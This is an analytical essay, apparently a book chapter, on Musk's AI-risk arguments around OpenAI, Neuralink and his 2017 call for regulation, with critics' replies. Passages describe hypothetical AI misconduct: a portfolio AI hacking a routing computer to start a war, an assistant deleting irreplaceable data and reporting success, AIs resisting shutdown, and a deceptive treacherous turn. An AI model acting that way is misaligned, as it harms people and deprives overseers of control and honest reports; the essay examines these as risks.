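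If making an AI safe takes six months of work that cannot start until the rest of the system is finished, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with rivals close behind would lose its lead. The same is true if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If many groups are near the front, Bostrom expects at least one of them to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

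The size of the effect is easy to calculate. If each of $n$ groups independently has a 5 per cent chance of being that careless, the chance that at least one of them is careless is

$$P = 1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

This comes to 5 per cent for one group, 23 per cent for five, 64 per cent for twenty and over 99 per cent for a hundred. The 5 per cent is invented, but any figure above zero gives the same pattern. In the earlier example of 1,000 groups, the 990 well-meaning ones protect everyone from the other ten, but they cannot do so if a single badly built superintelligence is enough to cause a permanent disaster.

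Armstrong (2016) found a further problem in a mathematical model of such a race. More teams and more hostility between them can raise the danger, as one would expect, but the risk also grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities. The model is simple, and according to the abstract, the results would need to hold up in more realistic versions.

Musk could reply that the well-meaning AIs would contain the dangerous one. Bostrom doubts it, because having many AIs does not guarantee that any of them will serve people. Many competing groups of modern humans once shared the planet with other human species, and the competition did little to protect those species. Laboratories that use the same published code may also build AIs with the same flaw, so the 990 defenders might all fail together. If having several AIs did help, one careful developer could build several evenly matched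 ones.

He also questions how long a balance of power would last. AIs might compete for customers as companies do, but a state enforces the law on companies. Without a state above the AIs, he suggests, people might resemble the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sided with a strong power in the hope of safety. The balance would also fail if some technology made attack much cheaper than defence, and he gives the example of an engineered microbe that is cheap to make and prohibitively expensive to stop.

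Openness might not spread power very widely. If everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computers and data, which favours rich companies and governments. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, made a similar point when he wrote to Musk in January 2018. If OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google, he said, publishing its research might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

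Bostrom favours openness about safety techniques, goals and plans. Outsiders can notice faults that insiders miss, and he thinks developers fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He also sees the attraction of starting open and closing later, as Sutskever proposed, because early publications would probably have spread anyway by the time they mattered. But a policy the laboratory can reverse is not a credible promise to share advanced AI. He calls his conclusions tentative, though on balance he thinks a closer race would increase existential risk.

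Publishing code is also in tension with Musk's calls for oversight. Bostrom notes that it makes AI harder for a government to take over, because it spreads the work among more people in more countries. This would also make AI harder to regulate.

### The assumptions that decide it

Most of the disagreement depends on how fast AI improves once it nears human level and whether its makers can control it. Musk's remedy makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy, because the main danger is then a bad or greedy owner. But if progress is fast and control is hard, Alexander is right and openness mostly helps the careless.

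The other two combinations are less clear. If progress is fast but control is easy, the first owner may dominate the world. Publication could prevent that only if somebody else can act on it in time, and that person may be Dr Evil. If progress is slow but control is hard, openness gives more people the chance to find the flaws in AI systems, but also to ignore them. Much then depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and Musk and Altman had simply assumed that it was not.

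Progress in the decade after 2015 was gradual enough for several companies to keep up with one another, which fits Musk's argument better than Alexander's cow example. The question about attack and defence has become more pressing. Alexander returned to it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, about models that anyone can download and run. AI had become very good at hacking, and critics feared that open models would let anyone break into any website. Defenders of open models replied that criminals would get the technology anyway and that everyone else could use it to protect themselves. Altman had given the same answer to the question about Dr Evil, before such systems existed.

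### OpenAI in the race

OpenAI also added a competitor to the race, whether or not it published anything. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that however dangerous DeepMind had been on its own, a close rival made it more dangerous. Musk's emails partly support this. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should do whatever it took to hire the best people. That December he told colleagues at Neuralink, his new brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake, since its "sense of urgency" was lower. Bostrom's model predicts that a race will produce urgency at the expense of safety.

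By the autumn of 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company, and OpenAI reports that Musk wanted majority ownership and absolute control. He told the others that his initial control would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. Sutskever and Brockman wrote back that the proposed structure still gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that a laboratory founded to prevent a dictatorship should not make one possible. At the 2026 trial, Axios reported, OpenAI's lawyer used this dispute to imply that Musk's fears about safety grew whenever somebody else was in charge. The dispute does not refute the case for distributing AI widely, but it shows that when Musk had to choose a structure for OpenAI, he relied on having the right person in control, at least at first.

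### The house cat

Spreading AI widely does not help if an AI escapes its owner's control. Musk's solution was to merge the owner with the AI. He presented the idea on 1 June 2016 in an interview with the journalists Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg at the Code Conference in California. He thought people would fall so far behind AI that it would treat them as pets. "I don't love the idea of being a house cat, but what's the solution?" he asked, according to Business Insider. On *StarTalk* the previous year, he had compared people to pet Labradors but had not proposed a solution.

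Musk said the solution that seemed "maybe the best" was to add a layer of AI to the brain. He called the technology "neural lace", a name from Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. The brain already has a limbic system, which deals with emotions and instincts, and a cortex, which does most of the thinking. Musk imagined a third, digital layer that would work with the cortex as the cortex works with the limbic system.

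He thought that people had already begun to acquire this layer but lacked a fast enough connection to their devices. Musk Wiki's *Code Conference (2016)*, a collection of quotations from press reports, has him saying "We're already a cyborg" and claiming that anyone with a phone and a computer has more power than the president had twenty years earlier.

In September 2016, in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, Altman (2016) asked Musk what a good future with AI would look like. Musk said that AI should be widely available, so that no company or small group controlled it, and that this had to be combined with a fast connection to the cortex. He said that if anyone who wanted such a connection could have one, it would "solve the control problem as well", since nobody would need to fear an evil dictator AI "because we are the AI, collectively". He described this as the best of the alternatives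 he could think of rather than something he advocated, and invited others to suggest better ones.

Each remedy does need the other. Wide distribution without the implants would give everyone an AI that might not obey them, and implants without wide distribution would give a few people superhuman minds. But Musk's statement of the danger had also changed. In the same interview he said he worried less about AI developing a will of its own "right off the bat" than about someone misusing or stealing it. Making AI freely available addresses theft only in the sense that a dictator would no longer need to steal it.

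### The bandwidth argument

The fullest account of the plan is Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a long article that the blogger Tim Urban published in April 2017 after interviewing Musk. Musk's main concern was bandwidth, the amount of information a connection can carry each second. He argued that a speaker's brain has to compress a rich idea into a slow stream of words, that the listener's brain then has to reconstruct it, and that much is lost on the way. Two people with brain implants could exchange the idea itself, in "an uncompressed direct conceptual communication". He called this "consensual telepathy" and promised that nobody could read another person's thoughts unless that person willed it.

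Urban compares information to a milkshake and bandwidth to the width of the straw. Computers drink through a giant pipe, thinking through a comfortable straw, speech through a coffee stirrer and typing through a syringe needle. He also cites figures collected by the neuroscientist Moran Cerf, which put thinking at 30 bits a second. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.)

That figure is awkward for Musk. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit per letter, because readers can guess so much of what comes next. Somebody who speaks 150 words a minute says 2.5 words a second, and a word takes about six characters including the space, so speech carries roughly

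$$2.5 \times 6 \times 1 = 15 \text{ bits per second}$$

The table compares this with typing at 40 words a minute, Cerf's figure for thinking, Bostrom's figure for the retina, and a fairly fast home internet connection.

| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Typing | 4 |
| Speaking | 15 |
| Thinking | 30 |
| Retina to brain | 10 million |
| Home internet connection | 100 million |

On these numbers, a perfect implant would let people communicate about twice as fast as they speak and seven or eight times as fast as they type. That would be useful, especially to someone who cannot speak, but the user would still be more than three million times slower than the internet connection. The estimate for speech also leaves out the information in tone of voice and facial expression, so the real gain would be smaller. Musk could object that 30 bits a second measures only deliberate thought and that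 an implant would reach the richer activity underneath. Perhaps it would, but he would need to explain how anyone could make sense of that activity, and Urban's article contains no explanation.

Musk planned to start with patients. Toh (2017) reports in *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers* that Neuralink hoped to sell a product for severe brain injuries, such as those caused by strokes, in about four years. Musk thought healthy people might be getting implants in eight to ten years. MIT Technology Review predicted that this would not happen, and saw only "a dotted line" between the crude brain recordings of the time and the device Urban described. Neuralink first put an implant into a person in January 2024. The patient, a man paralysed below the shoulders, used it to move a computer cursor.

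### Bostrom's doubts and Musk's partial answers

Bostrom had published his objections to brain implants in 2014, two years before the Code Conference, in the book that Musk recommended. Musk does not seem to have replied to them directly, though some of his remarks are relevant to them.

He has a fair answer to the objection that surgery is too dangerous for healthy people. Paralysed patients have much more to gain, and companies can make the operation safer by treating them first. Urban compares implants with mobile phones, which began as expensive toys for the rich. Phones do not require surgery, but laser eye surgery, another of his examples, shows that healthy people will accept an operation once it is routine.

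Musk did not answer Bostrom's objection that the brain already receives more than it can interpret. The table supports Bostrom, since the retina sends over 300,000 times as much information per second as Cerf's figure allows for thinking. Musk's best reply would be that he was mainly interested in output from the brain to the computer, which is slow, though faster output would help only to the extent that the person has more to say.

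Musk called consensual telepathy "uncompressed", as if one brain could simply copy another's idea. But Bostrom thinks that translating between two brains would take something close to human-level AI. If he is right, telepathy would arrive too late to prepare people for human-level AI.

Bostrom's hardest objection is that the computer part of a combined system would end up doing most of the thinking. Musk came closest to answering this when he compared the arrangement to the limbic system and the cortex. The cortex is the more intelligent of the two, yet Musk told Altman that they generally work well together and that he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. He hoped a digital layer would work as well with the cortex. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither can survive outside it. A company would build the digital layer, could change it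 with an update, and could run the same software on a computer with no person attached.

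## July 2017: the call for regulation before the US governors

On 15 July 2017, Musk argued for government oversight of AI, which he had earlier suggested at MIT, before more than 30 US state governors in Providence, Rhode Island. According to the National Governors Association's *NGA 2017 Summer Meeting*, Brian Sandoval, the Republican governor of Nevada and the association's next chair, joined him for the final plenary session.

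Some of the governors already knew Musk as a businessman. Nevada had given Tesla 1.3 billion dollars in incentives to build a battery factory there, according to Rindels's *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*. CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reports that he also met governors privately, and that three of these meetings touched on whether carmakers may sell directly to customers, which some state laws prevent Tesla from doing. He was therefore privately lobbying against limits on direct car sales on the same trip that he publicly called for AI regulation.

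The passage people usually quote is only part of what Musk said about AI. He explained what he wanted a regulator to do only when two governors returned to the subject during questions. e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview* prints the commonly quoted passage as the full transcript of the AI discussion, and Frost (2026) quotes the same answer in *The Elon Interview That Everyone Should Read*. The two governors' questions are in The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology*, a transcript of the whole session with a few errors.

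### "Regulations are immortal"

Early in the interview, Sandoval asked what governors should consider when making policy for new technology. Musk compared laws to the rules of a sport, which spoil the game if they are badly designed. He also warned that "regulations are immortal" because they stay in force until somebody makes the effort to repeal them. As an example, he said that in the early years of the car, many states required a person with a lantern to walk a hundred paces ahead of it. He wanted governments to review their old rules periodically and remove the ones that no longer made sense.

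Musk told the story as a joke, but it is also a good argument against the AI regulation he asked for later in the same hour. Lawmakers who feared a machine they did not understand had regulated it early, and their rule was useless.

### The case for regulating early

Sandoval then relayed a question about whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Sandoval was grinning, according to KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*, but Musk answered seriously. He said he had exposure to the most advanced AI and that people "should be really concerned about it". He added that people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street, "because it seems so ethereal".

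1. Governments usually regulate an industry only after it has done harm. Bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and an agency appears many years later.

2. Car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food hurt some people but not society as a whole. AI is "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization".

3. If governments wait for AI to do harm before they regulate it, they will be too late.

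4. Companies cannot slow down on their own. If a competitor is racing to build AI and you are not, Musk said, "they will crush you", and shareholders will demand more speed.

5. A regulator can slow "all the teams in the game" at once, by making them pause until it is convinced that they can safely continue.

Musk was roughly right that regulation tends to follow disaster. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and about a hundred people died. The following year Congress required drug makers to show that new medicines were safe. That was much faster than the "forever" Musk described, but it came only after the deaths. Congress has also regulated a technology early, putting nuclear technology under the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, more than ten years before the first American nuclear power station opened. That precedent supports Musk's case for regulating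 AI early, although reactors are easier to define than AI and uranium can be tracked.

Musk's argument depends mostly on the claim that AI threatens everyone, but he gave the governors little reason to believe it except his own exposure to the technology. He did not describe an intelligence explosion or explain why people might be unable to correct a powerful machine. John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, was still impressed. In Connecticut Public's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls that "you could have heard a pin drop", and describes the danger as weapons and attacks that shut off a city's electricity or water. Those would be terrible, but a country can recover from a blackout, and by Musk's own division they belong with plane crashes. Hickenlooper had therefore accepted Musk's conclusion without the claim that made it urgent,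 that AI threatens everyone.

Waiting for a serious AI accident before regulating would be too late only if the first one left no chance to recover. Musk had not assumed this in his 2015 reply to Hassabis, and smaller disasters would let governments respond in the usual way.

Hickenlooper told NPR that regulating an industry after it has grown up means "taking away something from somebody who's already got it". Companies and their customers will fight harder to keep what they have than to stop a rule on something nobody sells yet. This is another reason to start early, even if there is no catastrophe to prevent.

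The trade-off is easier to see in symbols. Let $p$ be the chance of a catastrophe without early rules, $r$ the share of that chance that the rules would remove, $L$ the loss if the catastrophe happens, and $C$ the cost of the rules, including useful inventions that they delay. Early rules are worthwhile if

$$p \times r \times L > C$$

Musk talked almost entirely about how bad an AI catastrophe would be, but rules that remove none of the risk are worthless however bad it would be. Most of his critics that summer disputed how likely a catastrophe was, how much regulation would reduce the risk, or what regulation would cost, and arguments about severity could not answer those objections.

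### Why companies might need a referee

Musk's account of competition resembles Bostrom's model, in which the least careful team wins the race. A simple example shows why even companies that dislike regulation might gain from it. Two companies are developing the same kind of AI, and each can either be careful or hurry. The figures are invented and give one company's profit after it has paid its share of the cost of any accidents.

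| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 5 | 0 |
| Company hurries | 8 | 3 |

A company earns more by hurrying whatever its rival does, making 8 instead of 5 if the rival is careful and 3 instead of 0 if the rival hurries. Both companies therefore hurry and earn 3 each, although they would earn 5 each if both were careful. If a regulator fines any company 4 for hurrying, the earnings from hurrying fall to 4 and −1, and each company does best by being careful.

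The fine works only on companies within the regulator's reach. A rival abroad can still hurry without paying it, and earns 8 while the careful company earns nothing. A national agency cannot slow all the teams if some of them are in another country, and the governors could not create one. At MIT in 2014 Musk had also mentioned international oversight, but he did not return to it in Providence.

He probably overstated the role of shareholders. OpenAI, then a non-profit, had none, yet he had pushed it to move faster. Another remark he made that afternoon supports his case better. Dennis Daugaard, the governor of South Dakota, asked whether cheap petrol would hurt electric cars. Musk replied that the price of petrol leaves out the "probability weighted harm" of changing the atmosphere and oceans, so it "does not drive the right behavior". The same reasoning applies to AI, though Musk did not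 make the connection. A company that takes a small risk with everybody's lives keeps the profit and bears hardly any of the expected loss, which gives governments a reason to intervene even if the company has no rivals.

### The comparison with aviation

Musk's example of a regulator was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees American aircraft and licenses SpaceX's launches. He said he found regulation "irksome", but asked the governors to imagine abolishing the FAA and hoping that manufacturers would not cut corners "because profits were down that quarter". He thought even extreme libertarians would want somebody watching the aircraft companies.

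This is a good argument for having regulators, but not for having them early. The FAA can judge an aircraft because engineers know a great deal about how aircraft fail. They learned much of this from crashes, through the kind of reactive process that Musk considered too slow for AI. In Providence he wanted companies to wait until "the regulators are convinced that it's safe to proceed", but he did not say what should convince them. Nobody in 2017 had a test that could show whether an AI more capable than its makers was safe, and Bostrom's treacherous turn is a reason to distrust any such test.

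Timing is another difficulty. An aircraft manufacturer can have test pilots fly a prototype before it carries passengers, and few people die if it crashes. Testing a superintelligence might itself endanger many people, so a regulator would have to intervene while the company was still building it. Rocket launches are a closer comparison, because the FAA licenses them largely to protect people who are not on board and never agreed to the risk.

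The FAA also depends heavily on what manufacturers tell it. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people, after the agency had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees. An AI regulator would probably depend even more on the companies it oversaw, since they employed almost everyone who understood the most advanced systems.

### The stock portfolio that starts a war

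During the questions, Hickenlooper asked how leaders should deal with something so large. Musk wanted them to learn as much as possible about the technology, and gave examples of its progress. AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go player, which people had thought was 20 years away or impossible, and robots could learn to walk from scratch within hours. He thought the greatest danger was "a deep intelligence in the network", which could start a war through fake news, forged emails and false press releases.

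His example used a real disaster. In July 2014 a missile shot down a Malaysia Airlines passenger jet over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Musk insisted that he did not think an AI had caused this and said he was "digging my grave here". GeekWire reports the scenario more clearly than the transcript, which garbles one sentence. An AI told to maximise the value of a stock portfolio buys shares in arms manufacturers and goes "short" on consumer companies, betting that their shares will fall. It then starts a war by hacking the airline's routing computer, sending a passenger jet over a war zone, and tipping off the soldiers below that an enemy aircraft is overhead.

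The AI prefers war because the fund makes more money from it. Suppose the fund has bet 100 million dollars on arms manufacturers and another 100 million against consumer companies. In a quiet year, arms shares rise by 2 per cent and consumer shares fall by 2 per cent, and the fund makes 4 million dollars. In a war, arms shares rise by 20 per cent and consumer shares fall by 10 per cent, and it makes 30 million. The calculation leaves out the passengers and soldiers. A human fund manager could do the same calculation, but law, conscience and fear of prison would normally keep them from starting the war.

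Musk had told a shorter version in *Lo and Behold*, a documentary about the internet by the German film-maker Werner Herzog, which came out in August 2016. Hackett (2016), in *Watch Elon Musk Divulge His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that the biggest risk was that an AI would follow the will of the people who set its utility function, who might not have thought it through, rather than develop "a will of its own". In his example, a fund could ask its AI only to maximise the portfolio, and the AI could decide to buy defence stocks, bet against consumer stocks and start a war. "That would obviously be quite bad," Musk added.

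The 2016 version explains the AI's motive but not how it starts the war. In Providence, Musk described the method, which used forged messages and diverted aircraft, but said much less about the badly chosen goal. Politicians who had just been through an election full of arguments about fake news could easily imagine the method. But the story now seemed to be mainly about hacking and propaganda, which people can do without an AI.

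The portfolio story is more plausible than the spam filter or the strawberry picker because the AI needs fewer powers. It has to break into one computer and send one convincing message. It might not have needed to divert the airliner, because the real one was on an ordinary route that other airlines were also using. But the AI's limited powers also make the story a weaker example of what Musk was warning about. A war between Russia and Europe could kill millions of people, but it would not necessarily end civilisation, and the fund's managers could still switch the program off.

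Two replies to Musk that month miss the point of the story. Yann LeCun told NPR that people who predict robot takeovers are projecting, because the wish to dominate goes with testosterone rather than intelligence. The fund in Musk's story has no wish to dominate anyone. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) quotes Fei-Fei Li, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, as saying that there are "no independent machine values", only human ones. Musk had said nearly the same thing to Herzog, but he drew a different lesson from it, that people can give a machine a goal that leaves out most of what they value.

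### Ducey's question

Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, told Musk that he had spent much of his time in office getting rid of regulations. He was surprised that Musk wanted them "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". If somebody invented a colourless, odourless, tasteless and explosive gas, Ducey said, people would want to ban it, "and then we'd have no natural gas". He asked what kind of regulation Musk had in mind "beyond slow down".

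Musk answered that the government should begin by gaining insight, saying that "right now the government does not even have insight". He proposed "a standard regulatory agency" that would first find out what companies were doing with AI and make sure it understood the situation, then make rules to protect the public. He expected most AI companies, though not his own, to "squawk" that this would stifle innovation or drive the work to China, but pointed out that aviation rules had not driven Boeing there. He said he was only talking about "awareness at the government level", and that once people had it, they would be extremely afraid, "as they should be".

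This was much more specific than anything Musk had said at MIT, and the first step was modest. The history of natural gas supports his case more than Ducey's. In March 1937 odourless gas leaked into a school in New London, Texas, and exploded, killing about 300 people, most of them children. Texas then required gas companies to add a chemical with a strong smell. This let people notice leaks in time, so nobody had to ban gas. Ducey could answer that the lawmakers knew exactly what they were dealing with because an explosion had already shown them.

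Musk exaggerated when he said the government had no insight into AI, since the Obama White House had published a report on it nine months earlier. But in that report the White House asked companies only for voluntary updates, and an agency with legal power to examine unpublished research would have learned more.

Musk also seems to have decided beforehand that the agency would find reason to fear AI. If no honest inquiry could find otherwise, there is little point in waiting for its result before making rules. But if one could, the agency might never make any rules, and Musk did not say whether he would accept that.

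### Insight and oversight

The session caused an argument in Silicon Valley. Mark Zuckerberg criticised Musk's warnings, and Musk called Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject "limited". Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Musk tried to calm the dispute on Tesla's earnings call on 2 August. He said that any risk to the public deserves at least insight from the government, that "insight is different from oversight", and that the government should understand what is going on before deciding which rules are appropriate.

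He also said he was not advocating "that we stop the development of AI" and called such accounts of his position a straw man. He said AI would bring great benefits, but that people had to make sure they did not "do something really dumb".

Insight means that the government knows what companies are building, and oversight means that it can tell them what to do. A company could lose a little privacy to insight without changing its plans. Musk's clarification is accurate about stopping AI, because he had never asked for a permanent halt. But in Providence he had wanted regulators to tell companies to "just pause and make sure this is safe", and otherwise to slow down. A regulator needs far more power to order a pause than to collect information. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) quoted that part of his answer the same day, so journalists had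 not invented the idea that he wanted to slow companies down. On the earnings call, he described the beginning of his proposal well but played down what he expected to follow.

### North Korea and a third world war

On 11 August, while North Korea was threatening to fire missiles at the American island of Guam, Musk wrote on Twitter that anyone who was not concerned about AI safety should be, because AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea". He attached a picture with the words "In the end the machines will win" (Fortune, 2017). He added that nobody likes being regulated, but that governments regulate everything that endangers the public, including cars, planes, food and drugs, and should regulate AI too.

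In Providence he had argued that governments could not wait to regulate AI because it was unlike cars and drugs. On Twitter he argued that AI should be regulated at all because it resembled cars and drugs. The arguments are compatible, but the Twitter one is weaker because it gives no reason to hurry. Its advantage is that it works even if AI only causes accidents and never threatens anyone's existence.

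The Hill's *Elon Musk: AI more concerning than North Korea* shows that Musk publicly celebrated his own laboratory's progress the same night he warned about AI. He wrote that OpenAI had become the first to beat the world's best players at a competitive video game, which he called "vastly more complex" than chess or Go. The game was *Dota 2*, normally played by two teams of five, but OpenAI's program had won a simpler one-on-one version.

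On 4 September, the day after North Korea tested its most powerful nuclear bomb, Musk wrote that the country "should be low on our list of concerns for civilizational existential risk" (KERO, *Elon Musk predicts World War III*). He was responding to Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, who had said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Musk called "competition for AI superiority at national level" the most likely cause of a third world war (Gajanan 2017, *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause of World War III*). In his next tweet, he suggested that an AI might start the war instead of a country's leaders, if it decided that a pre-emptive strike was the "most probable path to victory" (Futurism 2017, *AI Goes to War*).

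These tweets describe two dangers that call for different precautions. In the first, human leaders fight because each fears that a rival's lead in AI will become permanent. Putin's remark was close to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, and a government that believed Putin would have a reason to attack before its rival gained that advantage, as Bertrand Russell had proposed against the Soviet Union. Treaties and inspections might reduce that fear. In the second, a military AI with winning as its goal launches the attack itself. Like the portfolio AI, it has a goal that leaves too much out. A government can largely prevent such an attack by not giving a program control of its weapons.

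In July, Musk told the governors that companies race to develop AI because their competitors do, and that a government can stop them. By September he was describing a race between governments. The regulator he had proposed now looked less adequate, because an American agency might restrain Google but not Russia or China, and the US government might not want Google restrained.

### "They don't work in artificial intelligence themselves"

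Two days after Musk spoke in Providence, three roboticists answered him at an event at MIT. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* quotes Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of the field, as saying of people who give such warnings that "they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". People who do, he said, know how hard it is to make anything work well enough to sell. Brooks suggested that if Musk wanted regulation, he should start with the self-driving system in Teslas. Gil Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, thought the real worry was people stirring up fear for no reason. Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics said, "We will always be in charge of our technology."

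Brooks was wrong that the people worried about AI did not work in it. Shane Legg of DeepMind and Stuart Russell both did, and both had given warnings similar to Musk's. But Brooks was right about how hard it is to make products work, and Musk's own forecasts that day are evidence of this. Musk told the governors that within ten years almost all new cars would be autonomous and more than half of those made in the United States would be electric. With one year left, neither is close to happening.

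Brady's assurance is a prediction about the point in dispute. Musk himself had described a way to keep people in charge of a machine when Doug Burgum, the governor of North Dakota, asked about hackers. He said that a self-driving car needs a button that "no amount of software can override", which gives the passenger control and cuts the car off from the company's servers. This is a sensible safeguard for a car, because the passenger sits next to the button and the car cannot copy itself onto another machine. It would be harder to build for an AI on a network.

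The most useful part of Brooks's reply is his suggestion about Teslas, which asked Musk to accept for his own product the regulation he was recommending for other companies. Regulators already had a product and a death to examine, because a driver in Florida had died in 2016 while using Tesla's driver-assistance system. Musk's proposed agency, which would begin by finding out what companies were doing, would cover Tesla, although he did not mention the company.

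### What exactly would an agency regulate?

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, made the most detailed objection. In July he told Scharping that "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". He preferred better public information and "AI guardians", programs that would monitor whether other programs obeyed the law. By September he accepted some regulation. In a *New York Times* article that The Community Voice (2017) reprinted, he rejected Musk's view as alarmist and argued that AI was too "amorphous" a field to define and rein in, and that governments should instead regulate its effects, such as the safety of driverless cars. He also proposed that an AI system must obey every law that applies to its human operator, disclose that it is not human, and keep or pass on confidential information only with the source's permission.

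Etzioni (2017) said in an October lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, that the line between AI and other computer technology is unclear. A law against dangerous AI research would have to define which programs count as AI, and researchers would change their methods faster than lawmakers could amend the definition. A car or a toy is much easier to define. He said that if his car crashes into somebody else's, "My AI did it" is no excuse.

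That rule would cover Musk's portfolio example. The fund's managers would be responsible for the hacked computer and the false tip as if they had done it themselves, so they would have a strong reason to check what their program might do. This is probably enough for most harms. But courts punish people after the event, and fining a hedge fund would not undo a war. If the harm were large enough to destroy the courts as well, the rule would deter only people who had foreseen it, and Musk's point was that they might not foresee it.

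In his lecture, Etzioni gave the example of a laptop assistant that is asked to reduce hard drive use. It deletes a set of data that took years to assemble and every copy of a funding proposal, then reports that it has saved a lot of space. Etzioni and Musk agreed that a machine can do something terrible while obeying an instruction, but they disagreed about what makes this dangerous. Etzioni blamed a lack of common sense, which better AI might cure. Musk thought a more intelligent machine would be more dangerous, because it could do more in pursuit of the same bad goal.

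Etzioni responded by separating intelligence from autonomy. AlphaGo played brilliantly but could not decide to play a different game, whereas a computer virus has no intelligence and does great damage because it spreads by itself. He feared autonomous weapons and was fairly relaxed about intelligent ones. The distinction applies well to the portfolio story, since a program that only recommends shares to a human trader could not bring down an airliner. Its weakness is that people will pay more for a program that does the work than for one that gives advice, so competing companies have a reason to add autonomy, and many have since done so.

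His demand that every AI have an "impregnable" off switch may also be hard to meet. If advanced systems resist being switched off, as Omohundro's chess robot does, making a switch they cannot get round is an unsolved research problem. A law requiring such a switch would also regulate AI itself, not just its uses.

Musk's two-stage proposal addresses part of Etzioni's objection. An agency that only gathers information does not have to define a dangerous system in advance, and can revise its views as it learns. It would still have to decide whom to question, since thousands of companies used some kind of machine learning in 2017. It could have started with the few laboratories that said they were trying to build general intelligence. Those would have been easy to list, but the agency would have missed any secret project.

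### Too early, or too slow

Other specialists objected that the danger was decades away. Toby Walsh, who had presented the letter on autonomous weapons in 2015, told Scharping that most of the 300 leading AI researchers he had surveyed expected machines to take at least 50 more years to become as smart as people. He trusted safety researchers to find the right safeguards by then. Martin Ford, who writes about automation, called Musk's concerns legitimate but said the danger was probably at least 30 to 50 years away. He thought that worrying about it distracted people from job losses, cyberwarfare and threats to privacy.

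Those dates now look much too distant, but even in 2017 they were a weak reason not to collect information. If the danger is 50 years away, an agency that examines the laboratories will find that out at little cost, and will also have studied the systems that worry Ford. Walsh himself wanted immediate regulation of what he called "the stupid AI we have today", meaning biased algorithms, weapons, the use of personal data and the distortion of politics. He and Musk both wanted regulation to begin, but they disagreed about which machines it should cover.

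*Eyes on AI*, a Hastings Center scholar's reply in Issues in Science and Technology to an article Etzioni had co-written, came closest to Musk's two stages of insight followed by rules. The scholar agreed with Etzioni that distant existential risks do not justify regulating all AI development, but argued that somebody still has to monitor discoveries and decide which ones to put into use. The scholar considered existing agencies inadequate for this and said much of the work would fall to industry standards, with some means of enforcing them. Unlike Musk, the scholar did not express certainty that the insight would frighten people.

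Musk's weakest answer was to the objection about competition with China. Ford and Etzioni both warned that China would overtake the United States if Americans slowed down. Musk's reply about Boeing is a fair answer to companies that threaten to leave, but it does not address companies that are already in China and would not have to slow down. In the example with the table, these companies are the rival that the regulator cannot fine. Gathering information about American laboratories would not slow their work, so the objection applies only to the rules that come afterwards.

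In his lecture, Etzioni used Putin's remark to argue for staying ahead in AI, while Musk used it to predict a war. Both could agree that a lead in AI brings great power. Etzioni's advice is reasonable if the leading country can control its AI, because it would be better for a democracy to have that power than a dictatorship. But if nobody can control it, a lead offers no protection, because the country that gets there first has the accident first.

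The last difficulty is that, as Musk himself told the governors, regulators normally take many years to act. If creating an agency took two years, understanding the field two more, and writing rules and defending them in court another three, a government that started in 2017 would have had working rules in 2024, when the ten-year limit he had given on Edge ran out. If he was right about the dates, gaining insight first and then writing rules was barely fast enough. The government could have saved time by giving the agency the power to halt projects from its first day, but it would then have been regulating before it knew what it was dealing with, as Ducey feared.

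## April 2018: the "immortal dictator"

When Musk asked the governors in Providence to regulate AI, he told them that it endangered all of civilisation but said little about how. He said more in the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, released in April 2018. In one passage he described a machine that destroys people because they are in its way, and in another a superintelligence that takes over the world and rules it for ever. Several journalists merged the two scenarios, although people survive in the second and the precautions against each differ.

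### The film

The director, Chris Paine, had earlier made *Who Killed the Electric Car?*. His new film ran for 78 minutes and premiered on Thursday 5 April 2018. GeekWire reported that anyone could stream it free until Sunday. Early on Friday Musk posted the link on Twitter and wrote that nothing would affect humanity's future more than "digital super-intelligence". *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018) quotes the tweets, but neither that article nor GeekWire's identifies who paid for the free showing.

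He also tweeted "You are my creator, but I am your master", the line from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* that opens the film. Ducharme found the comparison opaque. In the novel, the creature says it to the scientist who made him, so the line fits an AI that rules its makers better than a company that uses AI to rule others.

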